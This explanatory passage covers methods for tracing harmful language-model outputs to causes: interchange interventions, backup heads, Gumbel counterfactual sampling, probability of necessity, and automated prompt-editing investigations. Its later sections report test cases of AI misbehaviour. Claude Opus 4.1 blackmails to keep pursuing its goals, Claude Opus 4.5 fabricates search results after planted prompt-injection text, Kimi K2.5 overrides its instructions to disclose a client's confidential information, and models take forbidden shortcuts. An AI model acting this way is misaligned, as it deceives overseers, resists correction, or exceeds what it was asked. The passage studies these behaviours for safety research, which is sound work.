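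An invented pair of inputs shows how exchanges can distinguish between the algorithms. In the base run, the range is 4.00 to 8.00 and the price is 3.00. In the source run, the range is 5.00 to 8.00 and the price is 9.00. The answer to both is no. Only the source price is above its lower bound, and copying the result of that comparison into the base run changes the first two algorithms' answer to yes. Copying the source's answer could not do this, because that answer is also no. The table gives each algorithm's answer for this pair and the accuracies from the study.

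| Algorithm | Value exchanged in the example | Answer after the exchange | Highest accuracy in Alpaca | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound only | Whether the price is above the lower bound | yes | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both bounds | Whether the price is above the lower bound | yes | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The midpoint | no | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Whole range | The range | no | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

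Alpaca makes mistakes on the task, which limits the accuracy even a correct algorithm can reach, although some exchanges happen to correct a mistake. The first two algorithms therefore fit about as well as possible, and the other two fit clearly worse. Each figure is the highest over many layers and text positions and the best of three searches, so all four somewhat overstate the fit.

Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca uses the two true-or-false variables, although the algorithm with only one scored slightly higher. These results are compatible because a network that checks both bounds will also behave as the one-variable algorithm predicts when an exchange concerns only the lower bound. The one-variable algorithm is a less detailed description of the same process. The researchers attribute the two-variable algorithm's lower score to the difficulty of locating two variables at once.

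The researchers ran several controls to check whether the search itself had created the match. Replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered the accuracy for both bounds from 0.83 to 0.53 at one of the best locations. A rotation learned with one price range was equally accurate (0.95) with another. Rotations also kept working when the researchers added irrelevant text before the instruction or changed the answers from "yes" and "no" to "true" and "false".

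The most revealing control used a LLaMA network with random parameters, which could not do the task. The search still reached accuracies of up to 69 percent, about the same as always giving the most common answer. Accuracy fell to zero on the transfer tests. High accuracy on the original type of prompt can therefore be an artefact, so the transfer results are better evidence than the scores in the table.

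Researchers have since used similar linear methods to study arithmetic and factual recall. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, Huang and colleagues showed in 2025 that locating such variables helps predict whether a model will succeed on variants of a task, such as one where the price is in Turkish lira.

### An invented algorithm for refusal

OLMo 2's habit of complying with some harmful requests once the user adds a formatting instruction shows how the method might apply to harm. The following algorithm is an invented illustration, not a published finding about OLMo 2 or any other model. It has three true-or-false variables:

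- *harmful*: the request is harmful
- *format*: the prompt contains a formatting instruction, such as a word limit
- *refuse*: *harmful* is true and *format* is false

The model refuses if *refuse* is true and answers otherwise. After finding candidate locations for *refuse* and *harmful*, an investigator could make the exchanges in the table. Every source request is about a different subject from the base request.

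| Base run | Source run | Value exchanged | Result that supports the proposal | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no word limit | Harmless, no word limit | *refuse* becomes false | Complies with the base request | Still refuses |
| Harmful, no word limit | Harmful, word limit | *refuse* becomes false | Complies with the base request | Still refuses |
| Harmless, no word limit | Harmful, no word limit | *refuse* becomes true | Refuses | Still answers |
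| Harmful, no word limit | Harmful, no word limit | *refuse* stays true | Still refuses | Complies |
| Harmful, word limit | Harmful, no word limit | *harmful* stays true | Still complies | Refuses |

The first two exchanges must both work with the same map. *Refuse* is false in one source run because the request is harmless and in the other because there is a word limit, but the value is the same in the algorithm. If only the exchange with the harmless source worked, the network would have something like a refusal variable, but the word limit would affect the answer by another route.

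The last exchange tests a rival algorithm in which the word limit stops the model from recognising harm. If the model used this algorithm, *harmful* would be false in the base run, and restoring it would bring back the refusal. The two algorithms give the same answers to all ordinary prompts, so safety tests could not tell them apart. A developer would need to improve the model's recognition of harm if it uses the rival algorithm, but train it to act on harm it already recognises if it uses the other.

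The investigator also has to read the model's answers, because if the model starts answering the source request, the exchange has transferred more than the intended variable.

This algorithm does not fully describe OLMo 2's behaviour, because the model still refuses most harmful requests that come with formatting instructions. An investigator could restrict the test to prompts where the instruction reliably changes the answer, much as Wu and colleagues restricted the price ranges. The conclusion would then apply only to those prompts.

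### Backup heads

After an exchange or an ablation, the rest of the network can still respond to the change, which can make an important component appear unimportant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found an example in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It ranked the correct name above the other 99.3 percent of the time.

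*Interpretability in the Wild* identified 26 attention heads that carry out most of the indirect object identification task. The heads roughly follow a three-step algorithm: find the names in the text so far, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Three of the heads, called name mover heads, copy the remaining name to the output.

To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. Ablating all three name movers reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured as a difference in logits (scores that the model converts into probabilities), by only 5 percent, although they had expected it to badly damage performance. The drop was small because other heads had taken over. The researchers selected the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. Four of these had already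 behaved much like name movers before the ablation, but the other four had behaved in different ways.

In the intact model, the name movers contribute much to the output, but someone who relied on ablation would conclude that they hardly mattered. Turning them off lets a backup take over, as with switch 1 in Pearl's lamp. Wang and colleagues found the name movers with path patching, which changes only a head's direct contribution to the output and keeps the other heads at their original values, so no backup can respond. Halpern and Pearl's test for an actual cause holds facts fixed in the same way.

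Ablation and path patching may therefore give different results for a harmful answer, and both can be correct. If ablating a component leaves the answer harmful because a backup component takes over, the ablated component's probability of necessity for that answer is 0, even though it helped produce the answer in the original run. A developer who wants to prevent the harm also has to deal with the backup.

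Backups also make it hard to know when an explanation is complete. With everything else ablated, the 26 heads reached 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues then removed the same heads from both the 26-head circuit and the full model, reasoning that a complete circuit should respond as the full model does. The two responded similarly when heads were removed at random or by type. But when they searched for the sets of heads whose removal made the two differ most, they found gaps of up to 87 percent of the original logit difference, so the circuit was incomplete.

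### When almost any algorithm fits

Causal abstraction allows maps other than rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that each layer preserves all the information in the input, that for every possible answer, each layer has an activation that produces it, and that the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm.

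The result is possible because, if an activation preserves the whole prompt, a complicated enough map can decode the prompt, carry out the algorithm's calculation and choose an activation that leads to the required answer. The investigator then credits the network with a calculation that the map performs.

Experiments confirmed that this can happen. Using a flexible map with eight layers, Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm for the Mary and John task almost perfectly to a language model with 410 million random parameters. They also matched it to small trained models that had never learned the task. One algorithm for comparing pairs scored only about 50 percent with every map, probably because even the most flexible map was too small. Rotations, by contrast, approached a perfect match only in the trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model got better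 at the task.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but still defend the definition. They argue that any map satisfying it gives an investigator real control over the network, which is enough for a minimal sense of "implements". They add that a good explanation must do more, because people usually want to predict what a system will do with untested inputs. An algorithm that fits only through a contrived map is unlikely to help them do so. Sutter and colleagues likewise describe their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and the proof does not guarantee that a map learned from limited examples will work on new ones.

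On this reply, the practical test of a hypothesis is whether its predictions hold. Wang and colleagues used their account of GPT-2 to construct sentences that should confuse it. Because the model detects the subject by its repetition, they inserted a sentence that repeated the other name too. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject instead, the rate was 0.4 percent. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without studying the network, but the result still tests their account because the prediction could have failed.

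The reply does not settle how complicated a map may be. Researchers usually use linear maps, and Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear one. But researchers have found such variables in small recurrent networks, so a linear search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a variable is absent.

### Several explanations for one network

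Even in very small networks, more than one explanation can fit the data. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass the interchange tests, and one algorithm could match different subspaces of the same network.

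Some of these alternatives are compatible. In Alpaca, the algorithm with one bound is part of the algorithm with two. Incompatible algorithms are a bigger problem for attribution, because they might trace a harmful answer to different components. New prompts or exchanges for which the two algorithms give different outputs can sometimes show which one fits the model better. If none exist, the investigator should report both algorithms.

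In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) avoid part of the problem by testing whether two models share an algorithm without specifying what it is. They vary the parts of each model that do not affect the behaviour, then compare the activations of the resulting versions. If the two models share an algorithm, versions of different models should be about as similar as versions of the same model. On the Mary and John task, average agreement was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two, consistent with earlier evidence that the families use different circuits.

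Such a test could help justify using a small model as a stand-in for a larger one. It requires activations from both models, so outsiders could not use it to compare an open model with a commercial one whose activations they cannot see.

### Activations that never occur naturally

Replacing part of one activation with the same part of another can create a combination that the network never produces by itself. Suppose its activations are always either (0, 0) or (1, 1). Replacing the first number in (0, 0) with the first number in (1, 1) gives (1, 0). The network's response to (1, 0) may reveal little about how it normally works.

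*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested three common intervention methods: moving activations along an average difference, using sparse autoencoders, and distributed alignment search. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural activations differed from each other, even when the interventions had the expected effect on behaviour.

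Grant and colleagues argue that how much unnatural activations matter depends on the claim. Such activations may be acceptable as evidence that a network contains a pathway that can produce a behaviour, but not as evidence that the network normally uses that pathway. Some unnatural changes are also harmless because the next layer ignores them. For example, if that layer computes only the difference between two numbers, adding 1 to both does not affect its output. But the same change could mislead someone studying how each number contributes.

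The researchers reduced the differences by also training the search to produce activations close to those from natural runs with the intended values. They tried this on the price task and on artificial data. The method would be harder to apply to the invented refusal algorithm. After the first exchange in the table, the request is harmful, there is no word limit and *refuse* is false. If the algorithm is correct, no natural run has that combination, so there is no natural activation to imitate.

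### Unstated assumptions

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines how openly researchers discuss such weaknesses. In its May 2026 audit, one person coded ten deliberately chosen papers, including the studies of Alpaca and GPT-2.

| Question about each paper | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
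| Does it test whether those claims could be false? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it use a performance measure as a substitute for stating its assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

For causal abstraction, they list two assumptions that high interchange intervention accuracy does not establish: that the correspondence between the network and the algorithm survives intervention, and that the match found by the search is not an artefact.

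In a second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers. They found no section dedicated to assumptions in any of them, and between 19 and 26 papers that substituted a measure for assumptions, depending on how the audit resolved disagreements. This evidence is weaker because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which cannot show whether a paper has a section on assumptions. The coders also agreed only modestly, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.26 on disclosure and 0.43 on substitution.

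Lin and Liu's coding of individual papers is debatable too. They record no test of falsifiability in the Alpaca study, although the random network and the transfer tests bear directly on whether the search had found an artefact. They also fault Wang and colleagues for not engaging with parallel pathways, but the GPT-2 study itself reported the backup heads and the failed completeness test. They still sensibly recommend that authors who make a causal claim list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

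### From the algorithm back to training

A correct abstraction describes the finished network. All the tests depend only on the network's parameters and inputs, so two training runs that ended with identical parameters would give identical results, even if different data had produced the harmful behaviour in each.

Confirming the invented refusal algorithm in OLMo 2 would show that a formatting instruction prevents refusal even though the model detects the harm. An investigator would still not know whether the model learned this from the preference pairs that Xiao and Aranguri removed, from earlier conversations or from both. The origin of GPT-2's backup heads is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues suspect that they result from dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, but testing this would require training models with and without dropout.

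An abstraction can still make a training experiment more informative. An investigator could repeat the exchanges on OLMo 2 checkpoints from before and after preference training. If *format* affected *refuse* only in the later checkpoint, the rule probably appeared during preference training. Repeating the exchanges on models retrained without the suspect pairs would test whether those pairs were necessary for the rule. The investigator would need to search for the variables again in each model, because training can move them. A rotation found in one model may fail in another that still uses the same algorithm.

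## Explaining one harmful output

Even a correct account of a model's algorithm may not fully explain a particular harmful response, because chance also affected which tokens the model chose. Whether the model would have responded harmlessly without the suspect training data therefore depends partly on what one assumes about the random draw behind the original response.

### Sampling as a fixed rule plus noise

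Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, separate the random part of sampling from the rest. One exact way to turn a model's logits (its scores for the possible next tokens) into a random choice is the Gumbel-max trick. For each token w, the software draws an independent random number U(w) from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logit ℓ(w), and picks the token with the highest total:

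next token = the w that maximises ℓ(w) + U(w)

Once the noise U is fixed, nothing random remains. The model then has the form that Pearl's three steps require:

1. Infer the noise. For each token in the observed response, an algorithm draws noise values from among those that would have made that token win. Many sets of values would have done so, so repeating the step gives different sets.
2. Change the model, for example by editing its parameters.
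3. Generate again from the changed model with the inferred noise. If the new text runs longer than the original, the extra tokens get fresh noise.

Suppose the logits are 2 for "Sorry" and 1 for "Sure", and the response began with "Sure". The noise for "Sure" must have exceeded the noise for "Sorry" by more than 1. If the changed model raises the logit of "Sorry" to 3, "Sure" is sampled again only if that gap was more than 2, which is true of about 44 percent of the draws consistent with the original response. With fresh noise, the changed model would produce "Sure" 12 percent of the time. Reusing the original noise therefore keeps the new text closer to the old one.

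Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to check whether common interventions have side effects. They changed GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B in several ways, including steering, instruction tuning and MEMIT, a technique that edits parameters to alter a stored fact. The original model continued the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences, and the method produced the changed model's version of each continuation. MEMIT was the most precise intervention, but it still gave a normalised edit distance (roughly, the share of the text that differs) of 10 to 15 percent. An edit that moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome should leave nearly all such sentences unchanged. In one example of instruction tuning, the sentence described an Egyptian weightlifter in the original model's version and a squash player in the changed model's.

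They also took 75 sentences in which GPT2-XL had placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6 percent of the new versions placed it in Rome and 45.4 percent still placed it in Paris, often with unrelated changes later in the sentence. A small change in the model can produce large differences in text, because one altered token changes the context for every token after it.

Instruction tuning is a training stage, so an investigator could apply the same method to a harmful response from OLMo 2. They would infer the noise from the model after preference training, then regenerate the response many times with that noise from the checkpoint from before preference training. Assuming the Gumbel account of the noise, the share of harmless results would be the probability of necessity (PN) of preference training for this one response.

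### Three values of PN from the same harm rates

We can see how much depends on the noise by treating the response as a single choice between a harmful and a harmless answer. The harm rate is 0.30 with the suspect data and 0.06 without it.

In the Gumbel model, the answer is harmful when the noise shifts the scores far enough towards harm, and this threshold is lower for the model trained on the data. If both models share the same noise, any draw that produces harm without the data also produces harm with it. The data then never prevents harm, so monotonicity holds and PN equals its lower bound, 0.24/0.30 = 0.80. If the models' noise is independent, yesterday's draw gives no information about what the model trained without the data would have done. That model would have been harmless 94 percent of the time, so PN is 0.94. One can also construct a sampling rule under which no draw produces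 harm in both models, and then PN is 1.

| Share of random draws | Shared noise | Independent noise | Opposed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from both models | 0.06 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Harm only with the data | 0.24 | 0.282 | 0.30 |
| Harm only without the data | 0 | 0.042 | 0.06 |
| Harm from neither | 0.70 | 0.658 | 0.64 |
| Harm rate with the data | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Harm rate without the data | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
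| PN | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1 |

The two harm rates are the same in every column, so sampling more responses from either model cannot show which column is right.

In this example the choice of noise assumption hardly matters to a court, because every value is well above one half. But if the harm rate without the data were 0.20 instead of 0.06, the plaintiff would lose with shared noise (PN = 0.33) and win with independent noise (PN = 0.80).

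Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities alone do not justify their choice of noise. They prefer the Gumbel model partly for its counterfactual stability, which means that an outcome can change to a different one only if the intervention multiplies the new outcome's probability by more than it multiplies the original's. With two outcomes, this is the same as monotonicity.

Another common method, inverse transform sampling, lacks this property. It lines up the possible answers in a fixed order, gives each a stretch of the range from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, and picks the answer whose stretch contains a random number. Suppose the possible answers are a refusal, a harmful answer and a change of subject, with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 with the data and 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 without it. In that order, the harmful answer covers 0.50 to 0.80 with the data and 0.90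 to 0.96 without it. The stretches don't overlap, so PN is 1. If the harmful answer comes first in the list, PN is 0.80. The order is arbitrary, so it is a poor basis for assigning blame.

These figures rest on two simplifications. A real response involves hundreds of token choices, and after the texts diverge the same noise applies to different contexts, so sharing Gumbel noise doesn't guarantee monotonicity for a whole response. PN could then be anywhere from 0.80 to 1. The 0.94 also requires the rates to describe a single prompt. They could instead be averages over many prompts, where 6 percent of the prompts always led both models to produce harmful output and another 24 percent always led only the model trained on the data to do so. In that case, PN would be 0.80 even with independent noise.

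### Beckers's objection

Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026), objects that the Gumbel method describes neither how language models run nor how people intend them to work. Real software uses a pseudorandom number generator, which is a deterministic program. Modelling that program literally would give strange results. If the generator took its starting value from the clock, the model's response to a different prompt could depend on whether the user had asked on Tuesday or Wednesday. Beckers argues that the intended model makes truly random draws, and that the Gumbel method replaces it with a deterministic one.

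His alternative is to run the model again on the other prompt. Each token depends on the prompt and all the text after it so far, so changing the prompt changes the distribution each token is drawn from. On his account, the original response then carries no information about what the model would have produced. If the harm rate is 0.30 with a word limit in the prompt and 0.06 without it, PN for the word limit is 0.94.

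This method is much easier to apply to commercial models than the Gumbel method, because it needs only ordinary access and not the logits. But Beckers's proof covers only changes to the prompt, and he leaves changes to the model's parameters for later work. Extending the proof to a model trained without the suspect data seems natural and would again give 0.94, but he has not yet defended that step.

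Galhotra and Halpern's independence assumption gave the same figure for training runs, but the assumption was doubtful there. It is easier to defend for one prompt and two finished models, because only the random draw varies.

Beckers accepts that keeping new outputs close to the original can be useful, for example when comparing several models with few samples. He considers it a bias in explanation, because an investigator is looking for changes that would have made the output different. He also shows that the Gumbel model makes some outcomes more probable for no clear reason. In one example, three outcomes have ordinary probabilities of 0.4, 0 and 0.6 after the change. Counterfactual stability rules out neither of the two possible outcomes, yet the Gumbel model gives probabilities of 0.35, 0 and 0.65.

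For those who want stability, Beckers proposes rerunning the model and excluding any outcome that stability rules out. The invented rates for the two prompts show that this can distort the alternative prompt's harm rate. When the original response was harmful, stability rules out nothing, and the alternative prompt produces harm 6 percent of the time. When the original response was harmless, stability rules out a change to harm. Since the original response is harmful 30 percent of the time, the alternative prompt's overall harm rate would be 0.30 × 0.06 = 0.018, although the measured rate is 0.06. Plain rerunning and the Gumbel model both reproduce the measured rate.

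The underlying disagreement is about whether to hold the random draw fixed. In Pearl's example of a bet on a coin toss, the result is held fixed because the coin would have landed the same way whatever the gambler bet. It is less clear that a model's random draw exists independently of the model and prompt it was used with. Until that is settled, the lower bound of 0.80 is the safest figure to report.

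### Finding the part of the prompt that matters

Anthropic has automated the approach of editing a prompt and running the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe a system called CHIVE, which looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests what in the prompt produced it. It has four steps:

1. The model under study gives 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations.
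2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags surprising behaviour that occurs at least 30 percent of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways. After each edit, the model gives new responses, and another model answers the fixed question about each one.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

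In 26 of 30 responses, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function called randomNum(max, min). It described randomNum(10, 2) as returning numbers from 2 to 9, but the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. If the unit is one response, PN for the original names is at least 0.96, apart from sampling error. Other names that suggested a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the mistake.

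This kind of investigation costs one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so they rely only on the measured effects of the edits.

### Interpretability tools and the transcript

Karvonen and colleagues used these measured effects to test whether tools that read a model's activations help explain its behaviour. They gave a predictor model the transcript and a proposed edit, and it estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it changed the rate by at most 15, and excluded the rest.

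Some predictors could also query one of three tools up to five times: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about another model's activations), or a natural-language autoencoder (which describes an activation in words). The table gives each predictor's AUC for telling effective edits from ineffective ones, based on 1,294 edits on Gemma 3 27B. Guessing would score 0.5.

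| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse at predicting. The researchers found no improvement on Qwen3-8B either, or when they varied the number of questions and tried to get the predictors to use the tools better.

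The tools changed the predictors' answers, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In one case, a model asked about streamers' goals looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned, because it had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder described the model as thinking of famous streamers, which led the predictor to conclude wrongly that changing the default would make no difference. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated a causal link between the two for only 3 of 479 effective edits.

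The result covers only tools that read activations, not steering or activation patching, which change them. Karvonen and colleagues left those out because an intervention could come close to running the experiment whose outcome the predictor was supposed to predict. Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. The same kinds of tools have helped investigators find hidden habits that researchers had deliberately trained into models, perhaps because those habits leave unusual traces in the activations.

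Anthropic often uses such tools in its system cards, where it may report that a model viewed a forbidden shortcut as legitimate. In a post about the study, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), the researchers point out that such a report reassures readers only if it implies that the model would not have taken the shortcut if it hadn't viewed it as legitimate. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive.

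Another option is to ask the model itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, and both were nearly as accurate as Opus 4.8 was from reading the transcript. But when each model was trained on data about the other, it predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The training had apparently taught them how a model tends to behave, without giving them special access to its internal workings.

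### A forensic investigation

When a model does something alarming, its developer needs to know whether it was confused, following an instruction or pursuing a goal the developer would reject. Some researchers call investigating this model forensics. *Model Incrimination* proposes forming hypotheses by reading the model's written reasoning and then testing them by changing its environment. Nobody knows the true motive in these cases, so the paper relies on agreement between independent experiments.

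Aditya and Gerson, two researchers in the MATS mentoring programme, asked Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, to improve an email seeking investment in a company. One of the company's files showed that its main client was using the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65 percent of runs, Kimi disclosed this in the email to investors, although its instructions were to make the pitch as compelling as possible.

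The researchers first replaced the file's contents with something mundane, and the disclosures stopped completely. PN for the surveillance material is therefore 1 in this test. In some runs, Kimi's output mentioned that it might be in a test. Its behaviour in those runs was almost the same as in the others, and the researchers excluded those runs from the later analysis.

Kimi's reasoning included concerns about ethics, the law, protecting investors and protecting the company, so Aditya and Gerson edited the prompt to remove each concern. Removing the ethical content had the largest effect of any single edit. It lowered the disclosure rate from 65 to 35 percent, so PN for that content is at least 0.46. The edits aimed at legal concerns and at protecting investors each lowered the rate by about 10 points, and the edit aimed at protecting the company had almost no effect. The rate fell to about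 3 percent only when they combined several edits.

Testing one factor at a time could also have missed a cause, because the prompt overdetermined the output. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it lowered the rate once other edits had removed several stronger motives.

Aditya and Gerson then varied who would receive the email. Kimi disclosed the concerns in 88 percent of emails to the board, 29 percent to a reporter, 23 percent to a regulator and 11 percent to landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that the recipient's financial stake matters, because a model moved only by ethics would have told the regulator more often. That is plausible, but reluctance to leak internal documents to the press or the state would also lower those rates. Kimi's stated reasons did not show which explanation is right, because it endorsed many motives at once and did not cite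 ethics most often.

### Prompt triggers and training causes

If editing a prompt stops a behaviour, the edit has identified a trigger, which is something in the input that the behaviour depended on. Such an experiment cannot measure the effect of training, because every run uses the same trained parameters.

OLMo 2's response to the request for a false message about a competitor shows the difference. The model complied only after preference training, and then only when the prompt included a word limit. An investigator who had only the finished model could identify the word limit as the trigger, but couldn't tell whether preference training had affected this behaviour, because the finished model would have given the same results if the earlier checkpoint had already behaved this way. For a harmful response to this prompt, PN is 1 for both the word limit and preference training.

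The blackmail tests also involve both kinds of cause. When Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction telling Claude Opus 4.1 to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, blackmail fell from 86 to 18 percent, so PN for that instruction is at least 0.79. This result is compatible with Anthropic's finding that extra safety training would have prevented most of the misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.

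Comparing models gives a little more information about training. DeepSeek V3.2 never disclosed the surveillance in the funding test, so something about how the developers made the two models probably explains the difference. But the models differ in nearly every part of their training, so the comparison can't show which part is responsible.

Anthropic proposed a specific training cause for an apparent deception by Claude Opus 4.5. According to the model's system card, Claude fabricated web search results after testers planted fake defamatory claims about Anthropic in the real results. Anthropic concluded that Claude had interpreted the planted text as a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. It attributed the fabrication to adversarial training in which the model had learned to ignore such attacks. This explanation is plausible because Claude's interpretation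 of the text matches what the training had taught it, but a direct test would compare versions of Claude with and without the adversarial training on the same search results.

Such explanations are easy to think of. An earlier Anthropic paper traced one model's habit of answering an English prompt in Russian to faulty fine-tuning data, in which translated prompts came with untranslated responses. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models only a description of the habit and asked for five possible causes. Claude Opus 4.1 named the faulty data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten.
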